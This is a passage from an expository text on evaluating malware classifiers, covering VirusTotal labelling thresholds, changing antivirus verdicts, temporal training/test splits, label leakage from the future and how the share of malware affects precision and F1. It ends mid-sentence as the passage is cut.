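Researchers usually label an app goodware if no VirusTotal engine flags it, and malware if the number of engines that flag it reaches the detection threshold. Most researchers discard the apps in between, often called grayware. An app with three detections therefore counts as malware at a threshold of 2, but is usually discarded at a threshold of 4 or 15.

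The threshold therefore affects which malware enters the test. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of raising the threshold above 4 in *LAMDA*, a dataset of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Of its 369,906 malicious apps, a threshold of 10 would remove 58% and a threshold of 13 would remove 70%. From 2022 onwards, detection counts were concentrated at the low end of the range. A fixed high threshold would therefore remove a larger share of recent malware than of older malware, adding a shift over time caused by the labelling.

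Malware that many engines recognise may also be easier for a classifier to recognise. Chow and colleagues tested this by rebuilding both datasets with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15, drawing three samples each time. HCC's average scores were:

| Engines required | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.46 (original dataset) |
| 15 | 0.84 (original dataset) | 0.50 |

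On APIGraph the effect was stronger in the last 18 months, when the score fell from 0.84 in the original to 0.79 at a threshold of 4 and 0.68 at 2. On Transcendent the differences could be due to chance. Chow and colleagues report a single figure for APIGraph's whole test period but a yearly average for Transcendent, so the two datasets can be compared only roughly. But the gap between them is more than 0.3 at every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain most of it. The samples' dates and sources remain possible explanations. Chow and colleagues did not report results for a version of APIGraph with matched sources, which would have tested most directly whether its mix of markets is responsible.

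They recommend a threshold of 2 because it keeps more of the malware population and because earlier research suggested that it is the lowest that gives reasonably stable labels. The main objection is label noise. A file that two engines flag by mistake is goodware labelled as malware, and a good classifier will be marked wrong for classifying it correctly. The score alone therefore can't show whether it fell from 0.84 to 0.77 because the malware among the newly included samples is harder to detect, because some of those samples aren't malware, or both.

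Haque and colleagues tested the effect of the detection threshold by pairing all their goodware with malware that exactly four engines had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. On test apps from the training period, the F1 of one standard classifier, LightGBM, was 0.85 at four detections and 0.84 at 13, and they concluded that the threshold has little effect on performance. But malware also became rarer as the threshold rose. Across the whole dataset, about 45,000 malicious apps had exactly four detections and only about 12,400 had exactly twelve, so malware fell from roughly 7% of the files to 2%. Rarer malware lowers precision, which could have cancelled out any gain from malware that was easier to detect. Their plots of the feature data suggest such a gain, since malware with few detections overlapped heavily with goodware and malware with ten or more was more distinct.

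Other researchers prefer slightly higher thresholds. *MH-1M* (2025), another large Android dataset, recommends at least four detections after experiments with different thresholds. Joyce and colleagues required five. No threshold can identify malware that every engine misses. *AndroTruth* (2025), which takes its malware from technical experts' reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family with no detections, and the usual rule would label them goodware. By contrast, more than 42 engines flagged even the Cookiethief samples that were hardest to detect.

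Discarding borderline files makes a test's labels more reliable, but a deployed classifier still has to judge those files. Chow and colleagues call the treatment of borderline files an open problem. A tester can at least report how many there were and how many the classifier flagged. Repeating the test with a different filter threshold would also show how much the score depends on the filter.

### When the verdicts change

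Antivirus engines revise their verdicts, so a label also depends on the day of the scan. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) recorded the daily verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 Windows programs for over a year. VirusTotal had first received all of these programs on a single day in August 2018. More than half of the changes in verdict were glitches that soon reversed, often the next day. When one engine's detection was enough to label a file as malware, about 42% of the files counted as malware on some days and goodware on others. When two engines had to detect it, only about 3% did, because changes by individual engines tended to cancel out.

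Researchers had generally not accounted for changes in VirusTotal's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 104 used a single snapshot of the results. Fifty used a threshold of one engine, which is more vulnerable to glitches than other low thresholds. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning files on three consecutive days to identify the glitches. They saw little benefit in tracking verdicts for months, because an individual engine's verdicts don't necessarily stabilize.

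Because a stable label can still be wrong, Zhu and colleagues checked correctness using 120 new malicious files, which they created by disguising the code of known ransomware (programs that encrypt a victim's files for payment), and 236 benign files. Thresholds below 15 balanced precision and recall well when the benign files were not disguised, but a good threshold was very hard to find when they were. Legitimate developers also disguise code, for example to protect their intellectual property, so this is a realistic source of false labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their verified set was small and contained only one type of malware.

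Votes from different engines are not independent either. Zhu and colleagues found clusters of engines with very similar verdicts, including one with GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. An app flagged by only these five would pass a threshold of 4, even though their votes may amount to a single vote. A smaller check on 2,071 Android apps over 46 days found the same glitches and much the same cluster.

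Later work extended these results to Android. *Maat* (2020) compared threshold labels with labels assigned by hand, using VirusTotal reports from July to November 2019. Thresholds of 3 or 4 engines were more accurate than a threshold of one engine or half the engines, but their accuracy fluctuated within those four months, especially for recent apps. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) traced some of the changes to VirusTotal itself, which had dropped engines that had correctly flagged two malicious apps, so a file's label can change even if the file and every engine's verdict on it stay the same.

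When Haque and colleagues compared older AndroZoo records with current VirusTotal results, 2,985 of their 369,906 malicious apps (0.8%) now counted as benign. The share was 5.2% for 2017 but below 0.1% for 2019 to 2022. Nearly a quarter of the 2017 apps had lost more than half of their detections. If a tester compares a classifier's performance across these years, some of the apparent drift may come from the labels.

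Joyce and colleagues waited before labelling their files. They retrieved a VirusTotal report within 24 hours of each file's first submission and another at least 90 days later. A benign label required zero detections in a scan at least 30 days after submission. A malicious label required detections from five engines with no known business or data-sharing relationship, which reduces duplicate votes. They discarded files that met neither criterion. They also found 6,315 files that no engine had flagged at first but that later qualified as malicious, and set them aside as a separate challenge set. If they had labelled files on the first day, all of these would have counted as benign. Because of the wait, a label may contain information nobody had when the file appeared, which matters when such labels are used for training.

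### How many files, and how many copies

More files cost more to download, scan and process, so a researcher needs some way of deciding when a sample is large enough. Survey statistics offers one. To estimate a share $p$ of a population of $N$ apps to within a margin of error $e$, a random sample needs

$$n = \frac{n_0}{1+(n_0-1)/N}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the least favourable case, $p = 0.5$, a margin of one percentage point requires 9,604 apps from a very large population, or about 8,060 from a population of 50,000. Estimating several shares at once gives chance more opportunities to produce a large error. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of shares. For five shares this raises the first figure from 9,604 to about 16,600.

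An existing method called DADA applies this reasoning to general characteristics of Android apps, such as file size and permissions. Chow and colleagues adapted it into STAS, short for "Statistically representative, TESSERACT-guided Application Sampling". They first defined the population as Google Play apps with upload dates from 2021 to 2023 and a detection threshold of 2. They then calculated the minimum sample for malware and goodware separately, and finally increased the goodware to nine times the malware. They compared the result with plain DADA and with a stratified version that omits the last step:

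| Method | Malware | Goodware | Average DREBIN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADA | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 |
| Stratified | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 |
| STAS | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 |

DADA's sample is big enough to represent Google Play apps in general, but it has fewer than six malicious apps per month, too few to train or test a malware classifier. The stratified sample and STAS have the same amount of malware. Scores on the two differ mainly because STAS has far more goodware, and so more opportunities for false alarms.

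The STAS sample of 196,450 apps takes substantial resources to process, and Chow and colleagues call it a minimum. Even at that size, the formula guarantees only that the sample resembles the population in the characteristics that went into it. It doesn't guarantee a precise score or good coverage of rare malware. A family that makes up one in 10,000 malicious apps would contribute about two of the sample's 19,645 malicious apps. Chow and colleagues admit this weakness, but consider it impractical to get reliable family labels for the whole population because VirusTotal limits queries and its engines name families inconsistently. They also took the 10% share of malware from an estimate published in 2019, which may be out of date.

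Joyce and colleagues used fixed weekly quotas instead. EMBER2024 contains 50,500 files from each of the 64 weeks between September 2023 and December 2024. Each week has 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign 32-bit Windows programs, with smaller quotas for five other formats, down to 250 of each class for Linux programs. The quotas were based on how many files of each type were available. Because every week has the same number of files, a surge in submissions can't dominate the dataset, and scores for different test weeks are similarly precise. The quotas also remove real changes in volume. If the number of malicious Android apps doubled in one month, the dataset would still contain 2,000 a week.

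Haque and colleagues aimed for a quota of 50,000 malicious apps a year but found only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025, so a recall figure for 2025 depends on 23 apps. They also had to exclude apps that their software could not unpack, often because the developers had disguised the code. Such apps are unlikely to be a random selection, so excluding them probably makes the sample less representative.

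Before adding a file to a weekly quota, Joyce and colleagues checked whether it was almost identical to one already chosen from the same week. They used TLSH, which gives similar files similar short digests, and discarded the new file if its distance to any chosen file was 30 or less. According to the research they relied on, this cutoff wrongly matches 0.00181% of unrelated pairs. If the same rate applied here, a file drawn late in the week, which is compared with about 50,000 others, would have 0.9 false matches on average. The sampler can replace a discarded file, so the quota still fills, but files that resemble many others are less likely to be included.

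The filter removes near-duplicates only within the same week. If attackers release a slightly altered copy of the same program every week, up to 64 near-duplicates can remain, with 52 in the training set and 12 in the test set. Some repetition is realistic, but it reduces the effective sample size. The dominance of a few large families also reduces it, since twelve families supply 34% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets.

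## Splitting training and test data by time

A tester with dated and labelled samples can imitate what happens to a classifier in use: train it on files that existed by a certain day, then test it on files that appeared later. This is a temporal split, in which every training sample is older than every test sample. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the kind of date that suits the deployment, and discard files with impossible dates, such as dates in the future.
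2. Choose a split date. Files from before that day go into the training set, and files from that day onwards go into the test set.
3. Divide the test period into equal slots, such as months.
4. Check that the goodware and the malware in each slot both date from that slot.
5. Set aside the most recent part of the training set, use it to choose the classifier's settings, and then retrain on the whole training set.
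6. Run the classifier on the test set and score each slot separately.

Pendlebury and colleagues used monthly slots and, as a rule of thumb, wanted at least 1,000 apps in each. Slots with fewer apps give noisy scores, and longer slots can hide a trend. They trained on one year and tested on the next two to see long-term decay. A company that replaces its classifier every three months could test over three months.

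The choice of split date can also affect the score. If a large family first appears in December, a split on 1 January puts its first samples in the training set, while a split on 1 December makes the whole family new to the classifier. Repeating the test with several split dates shows how much the score depends on the date chosen.

### Two constraints on dates

*TESSERACT* sets out formal constraints for a realistic test, two of which concern dates. The ordering constraint, which Pendlebury and colleagues took over from earlier work and call temporal training consistency, is the definition of a temporal split. If $Tr$ is the training set and $Ts$ the test set, then

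$$time(s_i) < time(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \in Tr,\; s_j \in Ts.$$

The newest training file must be older than the oldest test file, so if the dates are accurate only to the month, the split has to fall between two months.

The same-period constraint was new. It requires the goodware and malware in each test slot to come from the same window of time. For a slot that starts at $t_i$ and lasts $\Delta$, the published formula is

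$$t_i^{\min} \le time(s_k) \le t_i^{\max} \quad \text{for all } s_k \text{ in the slot } [t_i, t_i+\Delta),$$

where $t_i^{\min}$ and $t_i^{\max}$ are the earliest and latest dates among the files in the slot. Read literally, this rules nothing out, because any set of dates lies between its own minimum and maximum. The intention is clear from the explanation, though, and a version that a tester can check is

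$$t_i \le time(s) < t_i+\Delta \quad \text{for all } s \in G_i \cup M_i,$$

where $G_i$ and $M_i$ are the goodware and the malware that the tester scores together as slot $i$. This excludes a test that pairs malware from 2015 with goodware from 2013. It would still allow a monthly slot with all its malware from the first week and all its goodware from the last, so it's worth comparing the two sets of dates within each slot as well.

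Training data should meet the same-period constraint too, but breaking it there has a different consequence. The classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, which makes it worse. As long as the test data are sound, the score will correctly show how bad it is. (A further constraint, on the share of malware in the test set, is the subject of the next section.)

### The same classifiers under four arrangements

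To measure how much the dates matter, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2016, including 12,735 malicious ones. They kept malware at 10% of both the training and the test data and compared four arrangements. The F1 scores were:

| Arrangement | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation on all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
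| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Temporal split: training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

DREBIN loses more than a third of its cross-validation score under the temporal split, and MaMaDroid loses about 60%. Most of the errors are missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and flagged 965 benign ones, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and flagged 274. This pattern is expected when new families replace old ones, and cross-validation hides it by mixing apps from different years in the training and test sets.

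Training on newer apps and testing on older ones also gives the classifier information that it wouldn't have in use. Malware authors reuse code, so a later collection often contains variants of earlier families. Detecting old malware is useful, but Pendlebury and colleagues argue that high scores on this test are to be expected and can mislead.

When goodware and malware come from different periods, the classifier can use an app's age to tell them apart. Suppose Android introduces a new API call, and all the training malware is older than the call while much of the training goodware is newer. The call then looks like strong evidence that an app is harmless, although it only shows that the app is recent. If the test data have the same mismatch, this shortcut raises the score. In the arrangement in the table, the test malware was newer than the training malware, so checking only the order of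 the malware would not have revealed the problem.

Mariconti and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.73 for MaMaDroid on apps two years newer than its training data. According to Pendlebury and colleagues, that evaluation met only the ordering constraint, so it was not a fair temporal test. Its goodware and malware came from different periods, and its share of malware was unrealistic.

A mismatch can also lower the score. In the extended version of the study, which used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, Pendlebury and colleagues found that DREBIN scored 0.85 under cross-validation and 0.47 when trained on 2014 and tested on the next four years. With goodware and malware from different periods, it scored 0.30. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, scored 0.37 with the mismatch and 0.36 with the temporal split. The shortcut can lower the score if the test malware is recent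 enough to use the new API call, because the classifier may then mistake it for goodware. Testers therefore can't correct for mismatched periods by assuming that the true score is somewhat lower.

The classifiers also had less training data under the temporal split than under cross-validation, which may account for some of the drop from 0.91 to 0.58. Fewer than 58,000 of the apps in the original experiment date from 2014, whereas each round of cross-validation trains on about 117,000.

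### Earlier tests on later malware

Researchers tested classifiers on later malware long before *TESSERACT*. In *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, Kolter and Maloof (2006) trained classifiers on 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious Windows programs, using short byte sequences as features. They then tested the classifiers on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had gathered the original collection. Their best method, boosted decision trees, detected 98% of these at a desired false positive rate of 5%.

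This test was easier than a full temporal split, which may be why it showed almost no decay. All 291 new files were malicious, so the test didn't measure how many newer benign programs the classifier would have flagged. The false positive rate was also five times the rate at which Arp and colleagues reported DREBIN's results. A program discovered after the collection date may have been created before it, or may be a variant of something already in the collection.

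Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues (2014) made the first systematic comparison on Android in *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications*. They reviewed eight Android approaches from 2012 to 2014, including DREBIN, and found none whose data was clearly in date order. Their own dataset had about 200,000 apps with compilation dates from August 2011 to August 2013. They trained a random forest on the apps from one month and tested it on each later month. For comparison, they trained another on a random sample from the whole period with the same numbers of goodware and malware apps as the single month, so the size of the training set can't explain the difference between the two.

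With the random training set, precision and recall stayed between 0.5 and 0.85 in every test month, and F1 was roughly stable. With the single month, performance dropped considerably as the test months got further from the training month. When Allix and colleagues repeated the experiment with each month in turn as the training month, precision stayed at around 0.8 on average but recall fell over time, so the classifiers still recognised the kinds of malware they had trained on, but those kinds made up a shrinking share of the total. The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Pendlebury and colleagues, partly because Allix and colleagues counted an app as malware after a single antivirus detection.

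They also ran the test backwards, training on each month and testing on earlier ones. Performance again fell as the gap between training and test months grew. Newer malware evidently does not include descendants of every old family. This may be why DREBIN scored only 0.76 on older apps in the later experiment, compared with 0.91 in cross-validation.

A later peer-reviewed version, *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2015), concluded that training on a random set of known malware, as many evaluations did, gives significantly biased results.

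### Labels from the future

A training file can predate the test data and still have a label that nobody could have known at the time. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, were the first to measure the effect of using such labels. They used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, with the antivirus results from each submission. They had most of the files scanned again in February and March 2015, at least eight months after the collection ended. They labeled a file as malware if at least four of 32 selected engines detected it, and treated the label from the latest scan as the best available answer.

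The experiment compared three ways of measuring the same detector, a linear classifier. Cross-validation ignored dates altogether. A second method put the files in date order but used the latest labels for both training and testing. A third also restricted training to labels that were available at the time. For both methods that respected dates, Miller and colleagues retrained the detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. Detection rates (recall) were:

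| Measurement | At 0.5% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 92% | 92% |
| Files in date order, latest labels | 91% | 92% |
| Files in date order, labels known at the time | 72% | 76% |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, late labels raised measured detection from 72% to 91%, which is 19 percentage points.

Antivirus engines usually miss new malware at first and recognise it later. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. Most errors in early labels are therefore malware labelled as goodware. The dataset included 6,873 malicious files that no engine had flagged when they first appeared.

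Suppose a new malware family appears in the first week of March and no antivirus engine detects it until May. A company that retrains its classifier on 8 March has samples of the family labelled "benign", so the classifier learns to treat such files as harmless and misses the next week's variants. A researcher who repeats the exercise a year later has the correct labels. The classifier then trains on the same files as malware and catches the variants easily, so the test leaves out the hardest part of the job, which was identifying the new family as malware.

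Miller and colleagues call the missing requirement temporal label consistency. If $time(y_i)$ is the day on which the label of training file $s_i$ became available, it requires

$$time(y_i) < time(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \in Tr,\; s_j \in Ts.$$

This applies only to training labels. For scoring, a tester should use the most accurate labels available, however late they arrive.

One objection is that the real-time labels in this experiment were worse than a security company's would be, because VirusTotal scanned a file only when someone submitted it. If a file looked benign in week 1 and malicious in week 10, nobody knows what a scan in week 5 would have found. To allow for this, Miller and colleagues also ran tests in which every file's final label became available a fixed time after its first submission. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection rose from 76% to 80% with a delay of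 four weeks and to 84% with a delay of one week. These figures are upper bounds on what more frequent scanning could achieve, since engines can take much longer than these delays to recognise new malware. Even with the one-week delay, detection was eight points below the 92% reached with late labels, and this difference comes entirely from labels for files less than a week old.

Date order alone made almost no difference here, although it lowered DREBIN's F1 by 0.33. One reason is that a detector retrained every week is tested on files at most a week newer than its training data, while DREBIN was tested on apps up to two years newer. Miller and colleagues also kept repeat submissions of the same file, to reflect how common each file was, so some test files had probably already appeared in training. For a frequently retrained classifier, the timing of the labels can matter far more than the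 order of the files.

Many evaluations that respect the order of the files still use late training labels. The *TESSERACT* constraints don't cover label dates, and Pendlebury and colleagues deliberately used apps old enough for their labels to have settled, so their temporal scores may be somewhat too high. The effect is probably smaller than in the weekly experiment, since most apps from 2014 would have had months to collect detections before the test period began. EMBER2024's delayed labels have the same problem, because the labels for its last training weeks would not have existed when the first test files appeared.

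A tester who has dated scan results can train on the labels as they stood on the split date. Without dated results, the tester can leave a gap between the training and test periods. If labels take 90 days to settle, the training set should end 90 days before the test begins. This uses no future knowledge, but the training data is then three months out of date, and a real company might prefer recent files with less reliable labels.

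### Other ways the future gets into training

Developers usually process the data in several steps before training the classifier. If they apply any of these steps to the whole dataset before splitting it, information from the test period gets into the classifier even though the training files predate the test files. Developers can generally prevent this by deriving every list, average and setting from the training set alone and applying it unchanged to the test files.

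**Feature vocabularies.** DREBIN needs a list of all possible strings. A developer who compiles that list from the whole dataset includes strings that nobody had seen by the split date. This is mostly harmless for DREBIN, since a string that never occurs in training gets no weight. It matters if the developer shortens the list, such as by keeping only the most common strings. A server name that malware rarely used in 2014 but often used in 2016 would then make the list because of its later popularity.

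The risk is greater when developers use labels to select features, because the selection then reflects which features separate malware from goodware in the test period. Pendlebury and colleagues avoided this in the extended study by training the classifier on the 2014 apps alone. They then kept the 10,000 features with the largest positive or negative weights, out of more than two million DREBIN features. Allix and colleagues likewise chose their 5,000 features using only the training sets, by measuring how much each feature revealed about an app's label.

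**Scaling.** Many learning algorithms work better if numerical features have similar ranges, so developers often subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. If the average app grows from 5 MB in the training period to 15 MB in the test period, the average over equal numbers of training and test apps is 10 MB. Subtracting that average leaks information about the later growth into the training data. The effect on the score is often small because scaling ignores the labels. There is no effect on decision trees, which depend only on the order of the values, or on DREBIN, whose features are all zero or one.

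Developers have to choose settings such as the number of trees in a random forest. If they try 50 combinations on the test set and report the best score, they have used the test labels to build the classifier. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained trial classifiers on the first eight months of the training year and compared settings on the last four. Random cross-validation within the training year would also have kept the test data out, but it would have favoured settings that recognise further variants of known families, whereas the classifier needs to cope with new families.

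The alarm threshold is also a setting that is easy to overlook. Miller and colleagues varied the threshold on the test results and reported the detection rate at the point where the false positive rate was 0.5%. A company has to fix its threshold in advance and may get a different false positive rate on new files. The three measurements can still be compared because they all used the same procedure, but each detection rate assumes that someone can set the threshold correctly.

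Choosing the classifier with the best test score is a form of tuning on the test data, and its lead may be specific to that test period. In the original *TESSERACT* experiment, a neural network using DREBIN's features beat DREBIN by 0.64 to 0.58 in average F1 (AUT) over 2015 and 2016. When Pendlebury and colleagues extended the test to four years, with new data, the neural network averaged 0.49 and DREBIN 0.50.

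Third-party components can also introduce information from after the split date, for example a language model trained on later text. Searching the code for steps that use the test files won't reveal this.

Leaks in the code are easier to find. One check is to delete the test files from the disk, build the classifier from the raw training files, save it, and then restore the test files. If this classifier differs from the one in the evaluation by more than the randomness of training can explain, some step was using the test data.

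### What cross-validation still measures

Cross-validation is still a reasonable way to estimate how well a classifier would do if the data stopped changing. Pendlebury and colleagues accept it for this purpose if goodware and malware come from the same periods and the share of malware is realistic. Cross-validation can also show whether a reimplementation works. When their version of DREBIN reached an F1 of only 0.91 on the new apps, they ran it on the original DREBIN data, where it scored about 0.94, in line with the published result. The lower score therefore came from the different data, not from a mistake in the code.

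In some applications, the files to classify come from the same period as the training data. Allix and colleagues give the example of an app market that wants to find malware that has been in its catalogue for some time. By then antivirus companies have identified some of the malicious apps, and a classifier can train on these to look for the rest. Using later knowledge about older apps is legitimate here because the market has that knowledge when it runs the search. A random split can be a fair test if the labelled apps are a random sample of the catalogue, but often they won't be, because the malware that antivirus companies have already found is likely to be easier to find than the rest.

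Reporting a cross-validation score next to a temporal one also helps readers judge a classifier. If both are low, the features or the learning algorithm may be inadequate even for familiar malware. If only the temporal score is low, the classifier can separate malware from benign software when it has recent examples, and more frequent retraining may help. Besides drift, the gap between the scores reflects differences in training-set size and malware families that appear in both the training and test data. Using a random training set of the same size as the temporal one, as Allix and colleagues did, removes the difference in size. An additional random split that keeps whole families together roughly shows the effect of shared families.

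## Setting the share of malware in the test set

A temporal split determines which files belong in the test period, but not what share of them should be malware. This share affects precision and F1 even if the classifier's prediction for each file stays the same.

### How precision depends on the share

Suppose a test set has $N$ files and a share $\pi$ of them is malware. A classifier with recall $r$ and false positive rate $\alpha$ flags $r\pi N$ malicious files and $\alpha(1-\pi)N$ benign ones. In the formula for precision, $N$ cancels out:

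$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Combining this with recall gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi + \pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

For a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, a test on 10,000 files would produce these results:

| Share of malware | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
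| 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 7,200 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.89 |

F1 more than doubles between the top and bottom rows, although the classifier is the same. Most of the change happens below 10% malware. Above that, F1 approaches a ceiling of $2r/(1+r)$, or 0.89, because even perfect precision can't make up for missed malware. To be as precise at 1% malware as it is at 10%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.18%, an eleventh of its actual rate.

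People who ignore the share of malware when they interpret an alarm commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson applied the same formula to software that searches computer logs for attacks. In his hypothetical network, 20 of a million daily log records come from attacks. Even if the software catches every attack, its false alarm rate must be one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms are false.

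When malware is rare, a classifier can have excellent recall and a low false positive rate even though most of its alarms are wrong. Precision and F1 reveal this problem only if the test set has a realistic share of malware.

### The third constraint

The third *TESSERACT* constraint therefore concerns this share. If $\delta$ is the average share of malware in the test set and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated share in the wild, the constraint requires

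$$\delta \simeq \hat{\sigma}.$$

To measure the effect of breaking it, Pendlebury and colleagues kept their temporal split and raised the share of malware in the test set by removing goodware at random. The malware stayed the same, so recall did too, but there were fewer benign apps to set off false alarms. They also tried two different shares in the training set. The F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Malware in training | Test set with 10% malware | Test set with 90% malware |
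|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

When 90% of DREBIN's training set is malware, its score is 0.45 or 0.94 depending on the test set. By the formula above, a classifier with a recall of about 0.91 and a false positive rate of about 24% would get both scores. This calculation is rough because the published scores are averages over many months. An app store using such a classifier would flag about one in four harmless apps, which readers couldn't tell from a score of 0.94.

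The classifiers trained on 10% malware gain little from the easier test set because their errors are mainly missed malware. MaMaDroid's average recall was 0.20, so its F1 could not exceed about 0.33, which is what it scored. An unrealistic share of malware inflates scores most for classifiers that catch much of the malware but also raise many false alarms.

Cross-validation also needs a realistic share of malware. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a setting with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues cross-validated MaMaDroid on their own apps, its F1 was 0.97 with 90% malware in both training and test data, and 0.83 with 10% in both. They concluded that the share of malware explained most of the gap between 0.99 and 0.83.

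The share of malware should also stay roughly constant over the test period, because a change in it can look like time decay. Pendlebury and colleagues kept it between 8% and 12% in every month. In Haque and colleagues' LAMDA dataset, malware makes up 51% of the apps from 2013, 15% of those from 2023, 1.6% of those from 2024 and 0.05% of those from 2025. If the hypothetical classifier kept its recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.02 throughout, its F1 score would still fall from 0.88 on the 2013 apps to 0.53 on the 2024 apps and 0.04 on the 2025 apps.

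### How common malware is

Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware for Android after comparing four estimates. A large company in the industry told them privately that the share was about 6%. The AndRadar measurement study put it at around 8%, and Google's 2017 Android security report suggested 6–10%. In AndroZoo's records of almost eight million apps, it was 18.8%. The four estimates average 10.2%, using the middle of Google's range. A much smaller share would also have been impractical, because it would have left them with too little malware in each month or far more goodware to process.

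The estimates differ partly because they describe different populations. Chow and colleagues report that Google Play carried 95% of the goodware and 30% of the malware in AndroZoo, while the Anzhi market carried under 2% of the goodware and 29% of the malware. The ratio of malware to goodware was therefore almost 60 times as high on Anzhi as on Google Play. A test for one market needs the share of malware among that market's apps, and a test for a phone scanner needs the share among the apps that people install.

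Newer figures don't support a single value either. In the extended study, Pendlebury and colleagues put the malware share in AndroZoo at 16.3% in 2023 and warned against treating 10% as a universal benchmark. But AndroZoo accumulates apps from many years and markets, so this figure is weak evidence of the share among new apps on any one market. The DADA sample, which Chow and colleagues drew from recent Google Play apps without regard to class, was about 0.8% malware. The true share would be higher if the antivirus engines missed any malware.

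Chow and colleagues still used 10% because they lacked a better source and wanted to make datasets comparable. They say that finding the true figure would require help from industry. But for a test meant to represent new apps on Google Play, their sample is better evidence for a share near 1% than for 10%. At 0.8% malware, the hypothetical classifier's F1 would be 0.37.

For Windows, by contrast, Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research in which malware was the majority of software downloads. That research counts download events, whereas the Android estimates count apps, so one malicious program that many people download can raise malware's share considerably. Another difference is that no central market screens Windows programs.

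Pendlebury and colleagues found too little evidence to set a figure for the share of malware among Windows programs themselves. In the extended study, they kept the shares in two existing datasets, which work out at about 37% for the Windows programs in EMBER, a predecessor of EMBER2024, and 6.5% for the PDF files in Hidost. They argue that EMBER's size and varied sources make its share credible. This argument is weak because the makers of a dataset choose its share however large it is, as they did with the equal quotas in EMBER2024.

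### The case for balanced data

Many Android datasets have far more than 10% malware. Among the 42 that Chow and colleagues surveyed, DroidDolphin has 32,000 malicious and 32,000 benign apps, and OmniDroid has 11,000 of each. MaMaDroid's dataset has 35,500 malicious apps and 8,500 benign ones.

Haque and colleagues knew of the 10% convention but aimed for classes of equal size in LAMDA. They argue that a classifier trained on imbalanced data can overfit or learn one class better than the other. More malware also exposes the classifier to more families, behaviours and ways of evading detection. They add that this variety makes the task harder, because the classifier must handle rare and new families.

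The STAS sample, which is 10% malware, is more than four times as large as the stratified sample with the same amount of malware, so it needs more time and storage. A tester might prefer to use the extra time and storage for a wider range of malware.

These are good reasons to collect plenty of malware and train on it, but they don't make F1 on a balanced test set a good estimate of F1 in use. Balance can also hide differences between classifiers. The average scores of five classifiers ranged from 0.55 to 0.61 on the stratified sample, which had 42% malware, and from 0.27 to 0.46 on the STAS sample. The training data had the same share of malware as the test data in each case, so the test set may not account for the whole effect.

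A tester can still use balanced data to measure recall and the false positive rate, since neither depends on the share of malware. The tester can then use these two rates to calculate precision and F1 for any realistic share. If the true share is uncertain, the tester can report results for several shares, such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

This conversion works only if the test set has enough goodware and it is a random sample of the goodware the classifier will meet. With 500 benign apps and a true false positive rate of 2%, a tester would expect 10 false alarms, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. For the hypothetical classifier, the estimated precision at 1% malware would then be about 0.37 with 7 false alarms or 0.24 with 13. The conversion also assumes a pure prior shift. If malware becomes more common because one new family is spreading, recall may change too.

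### Tuning the training set

The share of malware in the test set has to match the share the classifier will encounter in use, which developers can't choose. They may choose any share for the training set, because that choice is part of building the classifier.

Training on a higher share of malware moves the boundary between the classes towards the goodware, so the classifier catches more malware and raises more false alarms. In general, the overall error rate is lowest when the share of malware in the training set matches the share the classifier encounters in use. But a company may accept more errors overall to catch more malware. Lowering the alarm threshold has a similar effect, but it only shifts the existing boundary, while retraining with a different share can also change its shape.

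Pendlebury and colleagues published an algorithm for choosing the share using the training data alone:

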